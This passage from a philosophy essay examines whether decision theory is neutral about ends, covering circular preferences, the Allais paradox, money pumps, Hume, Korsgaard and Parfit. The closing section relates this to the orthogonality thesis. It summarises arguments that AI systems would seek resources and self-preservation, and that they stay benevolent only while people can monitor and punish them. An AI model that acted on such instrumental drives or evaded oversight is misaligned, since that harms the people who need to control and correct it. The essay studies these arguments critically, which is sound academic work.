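Filipović's better objection is that Herb can pass the test. He may well prefer "Fiat instead of Renault" to Volkswagen, and hold whatever other imaginary preferences the test requires. As it stands, the example is a little too easy for Dreier to answer. Herb wants only a high return, which the alternatives he turned down don't affect, so moderate Humeans can fault him for choosing bad means. But if Herb cares for its own sake about which shares he has turned down, Dreier has no objection to him, or to anyone else whose concerns happen to match their circular choices. A Humean who accepts the grass client can accept this Herb too, but she can then no longer present transitivity as a limit on what a rational person may choose.

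People usually want an outcome because of some of its properties. According to Mamou, Pettit (1991) complains in *Decision theory and folk psychology* that decision theorists rank prospects such as "eating a small apple" and leave out these properties. Mamou describes a guest who picks a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely leaves the big apple for her host when the choice is between the two apples. Her choices run in a circle if the outcomes are pieces of fruit, but not if outcomes count as different whenever they differ in a property she cares about. Taking the big apple is greedy when the alternative is a small apple but not when it is an orange, so it is a different outcome in each case.

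An adviser who follows Pettit does not have to approve of the guest's concern for manners. She can also check the guest's choices for consistency, because the same properties turn up in many of them. If the guest cares only about size, flavour and manners, she may not rank two equally large apples differently because one is on the left. But decision theory is then not enough by itself. A theorist has to know which properties move a person before applying the axioms, and for this Pettit relies on folk psychology, people's ordinary understanding of one another's motives. His rule also fails to exclude Herb's preference, since "offered alongside Volkswagen" is a property too, and Herb cares about it. Pettit could reply that nobody would find such a desire intelligible. But then other people's sense of what is worth wanting would limit what Herb may count, and the rule would no longer be neutral.

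Mamou denies that decision theorists have to say how outcomes should be described. Savage wanted the description of a decision to include everything the chooser cares about. Mamou thinks a decision theorist can take such a description as given and test the preferences in it for coherence, while a separate theory should determine whether the description was right. He gives the example of a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone, but when they hear the same two programmes described in terms of deaths, most prefer the gamble. They are inconsistent only if "200 saved" and "400 dead" are the same outcome to them, and Mamou thinks decision theory cannot settle whether they are. He concludes that moderate Humeans need not take a position on descriptions, because their claim is about preferences over outcomes that have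 already been described.

This is a good defence of neutrality as a method, but it does not defend moderate Humeans, because they make a claim about reason. If the separate theory includes any requirement of reason about which differences matter, then reason requires more of preferences than coherence, and the exhaustiveness premise is false. Mamou acknowledges that an argument against Humeans might succeed at this earlier stage.

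Filipović would give up the fine distinctions and describe outcomes, such as a trip to Rome, as things people can choose and exchange regardless of what else is available. On this description, Maurice's preferences are intransitive but reasonable, so transitivity is a rational requirement in some settings but not in others. Someone in Maurice's position could take the first acceptable holiday. Theorists would no longer have to decide which differences between outcomes matter, but they would have to decide when a circle of preferences is reasonable, and they cannot settle that by coherence alone either.

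### The Allais choices and regret

The independence axiom raises the same problem. Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* describes Allais's example with prizes of $500,000 and $2,500,000. Following Savage, we can present it as a lottery in which one of 100 tickets is drawn at random. People choose between P and Q, and then between R and S.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
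|---|---|---|---|
| P | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Q | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| R | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| S | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer P to Q and S to R. Let the utility of nothing be 0, that of $2,500,000 be 1, and that of $500,000 be x. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers P to Q must have

x > 0.10 + 0.89x, which means that 0.11x > 0.10.

If she also prefers S to R, then 0.10 > 0.11x. No value of x satisfies both conditions.

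Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, examine the reasoning that led Savage to reverse one of these preferences. He noticed that P and Q pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do R and S. Only the first eleven tickets make a difference, and on those P pays the same as R, and Q the same as S. Savage found that he preferred $500,000 to ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000, so he kept his preference for P and switched from S to R.

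His reasoning works only if getting nothing on ticket 1 is the same outcome under Q as under S. A chooser who expects to feel regret will deny this. If she loses with Q, she has thrown away a certain $500,000, whereas if she loses with S, she would probably have got nothing anyway. Suppose that losing with Q has a utility of −r instead of 0, and that x is 0.9. Then P is worth 0.9, and Q is worth

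0.10 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.9 − 0.01r = 0.901 − 0.01r.

She prefers S, which is worth 0.10, to R, which is worth 0.099. If r is more than 0.1, she also prefers P, and so makes both of Allais's choices while maximising expected utility.

Regret is a real feeling, and few people would object to her counting it. But if every difference may count, a theorist can label each prize with the gamble it came from. No two gambles then have a prize in common, so independence has nothing to cancel and rules out no preferences. To keep the axiom from becoming empty, someone has to explain why regret may count and the colour of the losing ticket may not. Some people also choose P and S without expecting regret, because they value certainty. Adding regret to their outcomes would misdescribe those outcomes, but a theorist who leaves it out still has to decide whether "nothing, when I could have had $500,000 for certain"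 is a separate outcome even for someone who would feel no worse about it.

### Sen's polite guest

Economists who study only choices have less information for judging coherence. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or values.

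A common test of coherence requires that someone who picks an option from a menu also pick it from any shorter version of the menu that still includes it. Suppose a host offers three slices of cake, and his guest takes the second-largest. The next evening he offers only the two smaller sizes. The size she took before is now the largest, so she takes the other one and fails the test. Her choices are foolish if she wants as much cake as possible, but both are correct if she wants as much as she can have without taking the largest slice.

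Sen points out that choices are not statements. "It is raining" and "it is not raining" contradict each other whatever the speaker wants. But a person who takes a slice of cake asserts nothing, so her choices can conflict only relative to some aim.

In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (2008), Bossert and Suzumura reply with a formal test that allows for norms such as good manners. They start with a list of the choices that a norm prohibits, and ask whether a single ranking explains what the person chooses from the remaining options. The guest passes because she always takes the biggest slice that manners allow. The observer needs to know the norm beforehand, because an observer who could invent norms freely could prohibit everything except what the guest took, and everyone would pass.

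Sen claims less than Broome. To judge whether the guest is consistent, an observer has to know what the guest wants, but she need not think it worth wanting. A theorist who takes preferences to be states of mind can include manners among the things the guest cares about and then apply the axioms as usual. So Sen's argument counts against economists who hope to find inconsistency in choices alone, a hope that the choice-based reading of preference encourages. Broome's question comes up later, when the theorist has to decide whether there are limits on what a person may count among the things she cares about.

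### Hampton on means and ends

The philosopher Jean Hampton argued in the 1990s that the axioms of expected utility theory restrict preferences in ways that the instrumental norm, on which a rational person chooses good means to her ends, does not. She therefore rejected the common view that the theory is a precise version of that norm. If that view were right, the axioms would be as neutral about ends as the norm is.

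The woman who would accept no risk of killing an innocent person violates the continuity axiom because she gives one end absolute priority over another, not because she neglects any means to her ends. Someone who cannot say whether he would rather teach two more people to read or help two more people live to sixty violates completeness, but he may still be excellent at doing either. Even circular preferences need not violate the instrumental norm. If a man wants each of three holidays for its own sake, none of them is a means to another, so he can rank them in a circle without choosing a bad means to anything.

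If Hampton is right, nobody can defend the axioms by saying they merely help people pursue whatever ends they have. Each axiom needs a separate defence that applies even to people whose ends conflict with it. Hampton, like the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, also asked why people should obey the instrumental norm at all, but Hampton's point about the axioms does not depend on the answer.

### Money pumps

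The usual response to Hampton's challenge is that incoherent people defeat their own ends. Filipović traces the money-pump argument to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, and applies it to Herb. A schemer called Don can get Herb to swap a Fiat share for a Volkswagen share, then for a Renault share, and then for the Fiat share again, paying a dollar each time. Herb wanted money, so he has failed by his own standards, and Don did not need any opinion about what is worth wanting.

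Don can do something similar to the Allais chooser. Suppose she holds R but prefers S, so she pays him a dollar to exchange them. He then finds out whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven. If it is not, she gets nothing and has lost a dollar. If it is, she holds ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Like Savage, she would rather have $500,000 for certain, so she pays another dollar to switch. Whichever ticket comes up, she would have had more money by keeping R. (If she would rather keep the gamble, Don can exploit her preference for P over Q instead.) *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* also uses choices made in sequence to defend independence. A chooser who foresees the second offer can refuse the first, but then she keeps R despite preferring S, because she does not trust herself to stick to S.

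Money pumps work only if people agree about which outcomes are the same. Suppose Maurice has booked a mountaineering trip. He pays Don to change it to Rome, then pays again to stay at home. Don then offers him the mountaineering trip. Refusing would be cowardly, so Maurice pays a third time and is back where he started. Broome replies that Don has turned a pleasant stay at home into a cowardly one, which is like stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović objects that Don has no unfair advantage, such as secret knowledge. If people with transitive preferences can be drawn into such trades, nobody can recommend transitivity as a protection against them.

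Both seem right, so the money pump cannot settle whether Maurice is irrational. He has spent his money on avoiding cowardice if his two ways of staying at home are different outcomes, but has wasted it if they are the same. The Allais chooser who expects regret is in the same position, because losing the gamble will hurt more once Don has offered her $500,000 for certain.

The argument also assumes that people accept every trade they prefer. If Herb finds all three shares acceptable and is content to keep what he has, Don earns nothing. Filipović adds that Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig reviewed more than 100 studies of people who violated the axioms and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them in this way. Such losses are therefore probably rare, but defenders of the argument need them only to be possible, just as a person's beliefs can be inconsistent even if no bookmaker ever exploits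 the inconsistency.

A deeper problem is that the argument relies on an end. Herb is worse off because he wants to keep his money. Almost everyone wants to keep money or something else that Don could take as payment, so most people have a good reason to avoid circular preferences, at least if someone like Don is around. But a person could care more about acting on each preference as it arises than about what she has left afterwards. She would lose money to Don, but she would still have done what mattered more to her. A theorist who still calls her irrational is making a claim about ends, namely that she ought to care about how she fares over the whole series of trades.

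### Where an adviser has to take a view

Theorists can usually avoid these questions. A textbook problem about drawing coloured balls from an urn lists only sums of money as outcomes. As Mamou notes, this assumes that the chooser does not also enjoy looking at the colours. The assumption is usually harmless. The adviser could tell her two clients to choose the safe plan without deciding whether hospital beds matter more than lawns, or whether lawns matter at all.

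The adviser has to take a view when a client defends apparently circular preferences by drawing a distinction. Suppose the grass client is challenged about her circle of parks, verges and football pitches, and says that counting grass in a park is worse if she has turned down a football pitch to do it. The adviser can take the client's word, but if she always does, no circle in the client's choices will ever show that the client's preferences are incoherent. Or the adviser can ask what makes it worse, and reject the distinction if the client has no good answer. She has then judged something the client may want for its own sake, though a much smaller thing than a life spent counting grass. A decision theorist can take either course. Someone who accepts the exhaustiveness premise has to take the client's word, and must give up the claim that reason forbids circular choices.

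## The case for and against scepticism about ends

An adviser who always accepts her client's view of which differences matter may be a sceptic about ends. The axioms of decision theory cannot justify this scepticism, but philosophers have argued for it on other grounds. The best-known argument predates von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem by about two centuries.

### Hume on reason and the passions

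Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), attacks the idea that good people let reason overrule their passions. By "passions" he means desires as well as emotions. One of his arguments is that people use reason to work out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, or what causes what, and neither kind of knowledge moves anyone to act unless they already care about the result. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes. Hume infers that reason alone never produces an action. He concludes that it cannot oppose a passion either, because only a contrary impulse can hold a passion back and reason supplies none.

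Even if Hume is right about this, he has described only what moves people. A smoker may conclude that his craving is foolish and smoke anyway, and his conclusion may still be true. To show that no desire can be irrational in itself, Hume needs his other argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Something is contrary to reason only if it is false.
2. Something can be false only if it represents the world as being a certain way.
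3. Passions do not represent anything.
4. So no passion is in itself contrary to reason.

Hume allows that people may loosely call a passion unreasonable in two cases, when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist and when it leads someone to choose means that will not work. He thinks the fault in both cases lies in a judgment. A man who longs for a fruit because he believes it is delicious stops wanting it when he learns that it is not. Without such an error, Hume thinks it is not contrary to reason even to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, or to prefer what one admits is the lesser good for oneself. On his view, then, reason does not require prudence either. Hume knew that readers would feel otherwise, and he explained that some desires, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for reason.

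His third premise seems false as he defends it. He says he no more refers to anything when he is angry than when he is thirsty or more than five feet tall. But people are angry with someone or about something, and the grass client's desire is about grass. A sceptic can repair the premise by saying that a desire has an object but makes no claim about it. If nobody ever counts the lawn, the client will be disappointed but not mistaken.

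The first premise is harder to repair because, even for beliefs, being contrary to reason is not the same as being false. If the hospital client tosses a coin to decide whether his site will flood, believes the answer, and turns out to be right, his belief is true but unreasonable. A false belief can also be reasonable, as when someone wants a fruit because a reliable grocer has wrongly told her it is sweet. Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, points out that Hume ignores the difference between false beliefs that come from sloppy thinking and those that come from sensible thinking.

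A sceptic might reply that the coin-tosser is unreasonable because he has no evidence that his belief is true, and that nothing could count as evidence for a state, such as a desire, that is neither true nor false. But fear is neither true nor false, and evidence of danger can make it reasonable. Many people would also call a man irrational if he were terrified of a spider he knew to be harmless. The sceptic can say that this man's fear merely clashes with his own belief. Still, the example suggests that a state can be appropriate or inappropriate to its object without being true or false. Fear is appropriate to danger, and desire might be appropriate in the same way to what is worth wanting. Hume's argument about representation does not rule this out, so a sceptic needs some other reason to think that nothing is worth wanting independently of what people happen to want.

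### Disputes that no fact can settle

In *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954), Bertrand Russell defined reason as the choice of the right means to an end, and said that it "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". A definition proves little, but he had argued for the view in *Religion and Science* (1935). If one person thinks oysters are good and another thinks they are bad, they have nothing to argue about. Russell held that all disagreements about what is good in itself are like this, because nobody can find an argument to prove that anything is good in itself. He thought colour-blindness was different. We cannot prove to a colour-blind man that grass is green, but we can prove to him that other people can tell apart things that look the same to him. Russell knew of no similar test for someone who sees no value in hospitals.

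In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ayer challenged his readers to imagine an argument about values that does not turn out to be about logic or matters of fact. He held that when people disagree about a policy, they point out consequences that the other side has overlooked. If an opponent accepts all the facts and still disagrees because his upbringing gave him quite different values, they stop arguing and call his moral sense defective.

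Both writers assume that reason can settle a dispute only by logic or evidence. This assumption would protect even a method of forecasting that always fails. Suppose two forecasters have the same records of floods, and one expects the river to behave as it has in the past while the other expects the opposite. They agree about every recorded fact, and neither contradicts herself. Even if the river rises when the second forecaster said it would not, she need not admit a mistake, because by her own reasoning a method that has always failed is bound to work next time. If ends are exempt from rational criticism because no fact could settle a dispute about them, then so is her way of forecasting. If she is irrational anyway, the lack of such a fact does not show that ends are exempt.

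The two cases still differ, because nearly everyone forecasts from past experience, whereas people who agree about the facts often want different things. This disagreement is some evidence for scepticism about ends. But the evidence is much stronger for the choice between a hospital and a concert hall than for indifference to one's own agony, because hardly anyone is indifferent to that.

The philosopher R. M. Hare used his view, which was close to Ayer's emotivism, to help a friend who feared that nothing mattered. Parfit (2006) quotes Hare's answer that someone who says a thing matters is expressing concern about it, and that we can always ask whose concern it is. Since the friend was concerned about several things, Hare thought his friend could not sensibly conclude that nothing mattered.

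A theory like this, on which value judgments express attitudes, does not imply scepticism about ends. A sceptic might point out that, if it is true, no further fact about whether grass matters could show that the grass client is wrong. But the word "irrational" may work in the same way as "matters". Allan Gibbard proposed in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that to call something rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. On that view, someone who calls Parfit's man irrational expresses her acceptance of a norm against ignoring Tuesdays, and she need not be making any mistake. A sceptic who says that no end is more rational than another would be expressing acceptance of more permissive norms.

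### The argument from default

Some sceptics think they need no positive argument. Everyone agrees it is rational to take suitable means to one's ends, so anyone who says that reason requires more ought to prove it. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick called instrumental rationality the default theory, because every account of rationality includes it. He added that it alone does not seem to need a justification. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan cites Nozick to illustrate how dominant the wholly instrumental view of practical rationality once seemed.

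Nozick did not conclude that instrumental rationality is the whole of rationality, and he proposed further conditions on rational preferences. That conclusion does not follow from the agreement that instrumental rationality is part of rationality. If two historians agree that a battle took place but disagree about whether the king was there, their agreement about the battle is no evidence that he stayed away. Someone who wanted to believe only what all sides accept would suspend judgment about whether ends can be irrational. The sceptic instead claims that they cannot be, which her opponents deny.

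The sceptic can fairly reply that we should not believe in extra norms without need, just as we should not believe in extra planets. But astronomers do believe in an unseen planet when they cannot otherwise explain what they observe. Likewise, if Parfit's man is irrational, and nothing is wrong with his beliefs or with how his preferences fit together, we need a norm about ends to explain why.

Sobel offers an explanation of why instrumental rationality seems unproblematic. People agree more often about what to do given certain aims than about the aims themselves, just as experts agree more often about whether an argument is valid than about whether its premises are true. This explains the wide agreement about instrumental rationality without implying that aims cannot be assessed, since nobody thinks that premises cannot be assessed.

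### Whether instrumental reason can stand alone

The argument from default also assumes that we can accept the instrumental norm without accepting anything more controversial. Korsgaard (1997) denies this in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*. She notes that philosophers have argued about whether reason requires anything beyond taking the means to our ends, but have said little about why it requires even that.

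Part of Korsgaard's complaint, directed at Hume's followers, is that a norm cannot guide people if nobody can break it. On her reading, Hume takes a person's end to be whatever that person wants most, as shown by what they do, so nobody ever fails to pursue their ends. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, compares such a norm to the command of the king in *The Little Prince*, who agrees to order a sunset but waits until the sun will set anyway. Hubin agrees that such commands are idle, but he doubts that Hume held this view, because Hume says that people sometimes choose means that are insufficient for their ends.

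If people can break the norm of taking the means to their ends, the sceptic has to say why they ought to obey it. She cannot say that they want to, because the norm is supposed to bind people whether or not they have any such desire. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, points out that "You ought to exercise" applies only to people who have health, or something like it, as an end, whereas the norm applies to every rational being, whatever her ends are. Hampton argued similarly that nobody can make sense of instrumental reasons without appealing to objective authority, which is what many sceptics find mysterious in morality.

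This seems right, so a sceptic who accepts the instrumental norm cannot reject norms about ends on the ground that unconditional requirements are mysterious. But she may have other grounds. *Defending Instrumental Reason (1998)* replies to Hampton that the instrumental norm is no more problematic than the norms of deductive reasoning. A sceptic could therefore consistently accept unconditional requirements on how a person's attitudes fit together and deny that there are any on ends, though she would still have to explain the difference.

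Korsgaard also draws the stronger conclusion that nothing requires us to take the means to our ends unless some ends are themselves required. This would refute scepticism. The conclusion is plausible if the instrumental norm simply requires us to take the means, since a worthless end hardly seems to justify taking them. But the norm may require only that we either take the means or give up the end, in which case it does not imply that the end is worth anything.

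In *Against All Reason*, Finlay sets out and criticises a further argument of Korsgaard's. She says that to will an end is to commit oneself to pursuing it on other occasions, even when tempted not to. Someone who gave up whenever things became difficult or dull would never really will anything. Their desires would take turns controlling them, and they would not exist as an agent. Finlay objects that this gives people a reason not to always give up, but no reason to persist on any particular occasion. He adds that someone could ask why they should want to be an agent in this sense, and points out that Buddhists teach people to give up the idea of a self. Even if Korsgaard can answer him, this part of her argument requires only that people pursue their ends steadily, whatever those ends are, and the grass client may be as steady as anyone.

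Finlay thinks that a consistent follower of Hume should give up the instrumental norm. Hume never says outright that people may neglect the means to their ends without acting against reason, but his argument implies it, because a failure to act is neither true nor false. Many philosophers find this conclusion absurd, but Finlay defends it by trying to state the norm exactly.

Finlay first considers the rule that people ought to take whatever means their ends require. This rule would require a man to steal if he had decided to give his wife a sapphire ring and could get one only by stealing, so it must also allow him to give up the end. The rule also can't apply to everything people desire. Someone who longs for world peace but believes it would require killing half the world's population is not irrational if she keeps the desire and does nothing about it. Finlay therefore arrives at a rule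 about intentions. If a person intends an end and believes that some action is a necessary means to it, she ought to intend the action or stop intending the end.

He then argues that nobody can break this rule, because to intend an end is to be set on doing what one believes it takes. If a smoker resolves never to smoke again, starting now, and later lights a cigarette, Finlay cannot conceive of him as still intending never to smoke. The smoker has dropped his resolution, or replaced it with a resolution that this cigarette will be the last. Finlay concludes that the rule seems undeniable because it is a truth of logic, and that for the same reason it is not a norm. He thinks that people who call someone irrational mean something else, for example that a footballer who lost his temper, and with it the match for his team, let a passing urge defeat his more stable desires.

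In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, Raz (2005) describes a smoker who does not fit Finlay's account. The smoker aims to give up and, after several failures, believes that the only way is to stop completely. He does not yet intend to stop, because he is still working up his nerve. Raz thinks the smoker still has his goal and is not yet irrational. Finlay could reply that the smoker only wishes to give up, or intends to do so later, but that seems a poor description of someone who has already tried two other plans. If the smoker goes on working up his nerve for twenty years, he is surely failing by his own standards, so people probably can break the instrumental norm.

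If Finlay is right, scepticism about ends survives, but in a form that few economists would welcome. The adviser could tell her client that a plan will not work, but not that the client is irrational to neglect the means to her own ends. The argument from default would also fail, because there would be no instrumental norm for everyone to agree on.

Raz was defending an earlier paper, *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005), in which he denied that there is a special kind of rationality about means. He distinguishes the reasons people have from the ends they adopt. A would-be murderer does not acquire a reason to poison his victim by deciding to kill him. Annabel cares only about her career, so feeding her two-year-old is not one of her ends, but she still has a reason to buy food for the child. Raz concludes that reasons to take means depend on whether there is good reason to do what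 those means make possible.

Raz agrees that people can be irrational when they fail to pursue their own ends, but says they can show the same fault in failing to adopt an end. One lecturer believes she ought to care about how well she teaches but is too weak-willed to make it an end. Another does care, but is too weak-willed to write the detailed essay comments she believes good teaching requires. Their failing is the same, though only the second fails to take the means to an end. Raz says the same of people who dither. If he is right, a sceptic cannot begin with a self-contained part of reason that deals only with means.

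Sobel replies that Raz should have widened the category instead of abolishing it. Both lecturers fail to follow their own advice, which Sobel calls an executive failure. This failure differs from being wrong about what is valuable, much as an invalid argument differs from one with a false premise. Raz answers that both kinds of failure involve the same rational capacity, but Sobel can accept this and still distinguish the ways that capacity goes wrong.

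Sceptics should welcome Sobel's wider category, because it lets them say that only executive failures are contrary to reason. The first lecturer is still a problem for them. They can criticise her for not acting on her belief that she ought to care about teaching, but they must also say whether that belief could be true. If it could, there are facts about what people ought to care about, and a lecturer who has never thought about teaching may be overlooking one.

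### Future Tuesdays and the radio man

Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care what he will feel on future Tuesdays, and designed the case so that no false belief could explain the indifference. The man knows that an operation on Tuesday will hurt as much as one on any other day, and that he is the person who will feel it. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought it plainly irrational to prefer the worse of two pains merely because of the day on which it falls, and the man's preference would also violate Broome's requirements of indifference.

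A sceptic who looks for incoherence in the man's preferences on Monday will find them consistent with one another. He knows that on Tuesday he will hate the agony and wish he had chosen differently, but on Monday he does not care what he will wish on Tuesday. Saying that he ought to care would be telling him what to care about, which is the kind of judgment the sceptic rejects.

Sharon Street holds in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values, so someone whose indifference fitted perfectly with everything else he valued would be making no mistake. She thinks readers find Parfit's man irrational partly because the sketch is so brief that they imagine someone much like themselves, whose indifference would clash with his other concerns. If they imagined a thoroughly coherent person of this kind in detail, she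 thinks, he would seem very strange, perhaps even alien, but not mistaken.

Street is probably right that readers fill in the sketch from their own lives. A real patient who chose agony on a Tuesday would want to be fit for work on Wednesday and to avoid frightening his children. But even if we set these concerns aside, many of us will still think that the agony itself gives him a reason to avoid it. Street can call that reaction a product of our own values, which it may be, but her opponents can say the same about her willingness to excuse him. The example is evidence against scepticism for anyone who still has the reaction after thinking it through. It will not persuade a sceptic who lacks the reaction, who can follow Hume and call the man imprudent without calling him irrational.

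In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn imagines being in a state that makes him turn on any radio he finds switched off, though he does not want to hear music, news or anything else. He cannot see how this state would give him even a weak reason to turn on radios. He concludes that a desire can make an action reasonable only if the person sees something good in what she wants.

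Quinn argues against the idea that desires are enough to create reasons. He does not claim that one end is less rational than another, so a sceptic could agree with him about the radios. But if he is right, the instrumental norm gives people reasons only when their ends seem good to them, and the argument from default becomes much less simple.

A follower of Hume can reply that the radio man has no end, only a compulsion. Hubin says that reasons depend on an agent's desires, values or similar states, and the man does not seem to value anything about radios. Suppose we change the story so that he does: he takes pleasure in a radio that is on and feels sorry for himself when he has to leave one off. Most people would then allow that he has some reason to turn radios on. He would resemble the man in Rawls's example, whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Quinn could answer that the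 pleasure is good and supplies the reason. To separate Quinn's view from Hume's, we would need someone who cares deeply about radios but gets no pleasure from them and sees nothing good in them, and it is hard to say what his caring would consist in. Parfit's man is the better test of scepticism because he clearly has preferences and there is little doubt about what they are.

### Reasoning about ends by specifying them

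So far, both sides have mostly assumed that a person knows what her ends are. Several philosophers think that much practical reasoning consists in working this out. Aurel Kolnai argued in 1962 that we deliberate about ends, against the traditional view, taken from Aristotle, that we deliberate only about means. Sylvan attributes to Kolnai the view that all truly practical reasoning is about ends, because working out what will bring about a result is reasoning about facts.

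In the 1970s David Wiggins developed the idea that deliberation can settle what an end consists in, as well as how to achieve it. People often begin with a vague aim, such as an interesting holiday or a satisfying career. Their difficulty is in knowing what would count as achieving the aim, rather than in finding the means. Henry Richardson gave a fuller account in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Sylvan adapts one of Richardson's examples, in which a diner wants something light and vegetarian, sees that the only such dish on the menu is a salad, and finds that she would like it very much. Eating the salad is what her aim amounts to on this occasion, not a means to it, and she wants to eat it for its own sake.

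The hospital client could reason in this way. He wants to do something for the health of the town. He had pictured a surgical ward, but after talking to local doctors he decides that this means a maternity ward. He has made his end more definite, rather than found a cause of something he already had in view. If he later finds that a ward would leave nothing for home visits, which he also cares about, he may revise the end again. Richardson thought that people can make their ends more rational by adjusting them until they fit together and support one another.

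A sceptic can accept most of this, because each step begins from something the client already wants, and the test is whether his ends form a coherent whole. This coherence is richer than the kind the axioms of decision theory require, since it depends on whether one end helps to explain the point of another. A sceptic who accepts it has to give up the idea that people's ends are finished before they start reasoning, but she can still say that no finished end is in itself more rational than another.

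The sceptic has difficulty explaining what makes a specification correct. Suppose the client decides that the best way to serve the town's health is to give every household a portrait of himself. The sceptic can say that he has misunderstood the word "health", or that the portraits would conflict with something else he wants. This reply is harder to apply to Wiggins's examples. A person can be wrong about whether a career would be satisfying, and she may find out only by seeing what is worthwhile in a kind of work she had dismissed. If "worthwhile" means only that she would come to like the work, the sceptic can accept this too. But if she has discovered something about the work that makes it worth liking, she has learned a fact about ends. People who change careers often say they have made such a discovery, but the practice of specifying ends does not settle whether they are right.

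### Whether economics lends any support

Hume's premises are about what desires represent, and Russell's and Ayer's are about how disputes end. An economist's accurate predictions of what people buy would not be evidence for or against any of these premises.

The success of economics does not clearly support the argument from default, though that argument may seem more likely to gain from it. Economists and decision theorists have a precise theory of choice for given preferences, and nobody has a comparable theory of which ends to have, but precision shows only that a subject lends itself to mathematics. And if, as Hampton objects, the axioms go beyond the instrumental norm, the success of expected utility theory is not straightforwardly a success for that norm.

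The choice-based reading of preference makes the connection weaker still. Hubin imagines a spa that charges a dollar to enter each room. Arnold pays for the jacuzzi, then the sauna, then the pool, and then the jacuzzi again. He looks like the victim of a money pump, but he has simply enjoyed his evening. Hubin argues that if preferences are nothing more than choices, an observer can always find preferences that make sense of what someone does, so nobody can fail to maximise her utility. Fitting a utility function to people's behaviour on these terms therefore does not confirm that people ought to take the means to their ends, let alone that reason demands nothing else.

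Ayer claims that people change their aims in response to argument only when they learn new facts or notice a contradiction. Economists could in principle test this, but they would have to record what people wanted before and after a discussion in which nobody mentioned a new fact. Models that hold preferences fixed cannot provide evidence for the claim, because they assume that preferences don't change.

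## What arguments for the orthogonality thesis take from decision theory

Researchers who try to predict the goals of future machines often describe those machines as economists describe consumers. *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls expected utility maximisation a perspective that the two fields share. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Its main defenders do not base it on economists' neutrality about ends, although someone could argue that, since decision theorists do not assess ends, a perfectly rational machine could want anything.

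### Goals in the economists' format

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro took utility functions from microeconomics. In a talk on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2009), he imagines a program that can play both chess and checkers. To choose between them, the program has to weigh one goal against the other, and he uses utility functions and the expected utility theorem for this. He had argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that self-improving machines will come to represent their goals as utility functions and will try to behave like rational economic agents. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) points out that most goals require physical and computational resources, so a machine that maximises expected utility will tend to seek more of them, whatever its final goal.

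Omohundro argues that a machine with a harmless goal, such as playing chess, could still do harm. He takes the goal as given and asks what would serve it, as an economist does with a shopper's tastes, so his argument doesn't depend on whether chess is a rational thing to want. His prediction that machines will turn themselves into utility maximisers is less secure. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the theorem behind this prediction does not directly imply any such drive, and that real agents can only be approximately rational. This seems right, because the theorem establishes which rankings a utility function can represent, not whether a machine will rewrite itself until it has such a ranking. But the dispute is about how well a model will fit future machines, and neither side has to say whether any end is irrational.

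In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, measures a machine's intelligence by how far its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. He also gives the best-known illustration of why a machine would protect itself, which is that it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Tarsney repeats it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Russell mainly worries that people will choose machines' objectives badly, as King Midas chose badly when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. He can call an objective disastrous for people without deciding whether a machine that pursued it would be irrational.

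Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which greater intelligence might make an agent kinder. The agent might find that kindness serves its existing ends, have lasting benevolent dispositions, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, summarises a talk in which Fox said that kindness is a useful means to an agent's ends when others can monitor, punish and reward it, which people may be unable to do to a superintelligence.

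Fox denied only that benevolence must follow from superintelligence. If reason required every agent to value human welfare for its own sake, a very intelligent agent might find this out. But Fox would not need scepticism about ends to answer this, provided that an agent could miss the requirement and still be good at prediction and planning. He could then accept that an agent indifferent to human welfare is missing something important.

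### Bostrom's definition of intelligence

Bostrom's paper uses little decision theory and proves no theorem. He adopts the idea that skill in choosing means is separate from having the right ends, and defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the words "reason" and "rationality" because some philosophers use them for something more demanding. He wants to know what powerful machines would do, and a machine could be powerful without meeting that more demanding standard.

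It is easy to read an argument into this definition:

1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means.
2. This definition does not mention any final goal.
3. So more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

The argument is invalid. A triangle with three equal angles must also have three equal sides, even though its definition does not mention the lengths of its sides. Skill at planning might likewise require some goals or exclude others, for reasons that its definition does not show. We could make the argument valid by adding the premise that nothing about the skill ties it to particular goals, but that premise is very nearly the orthogonality thesis itself.

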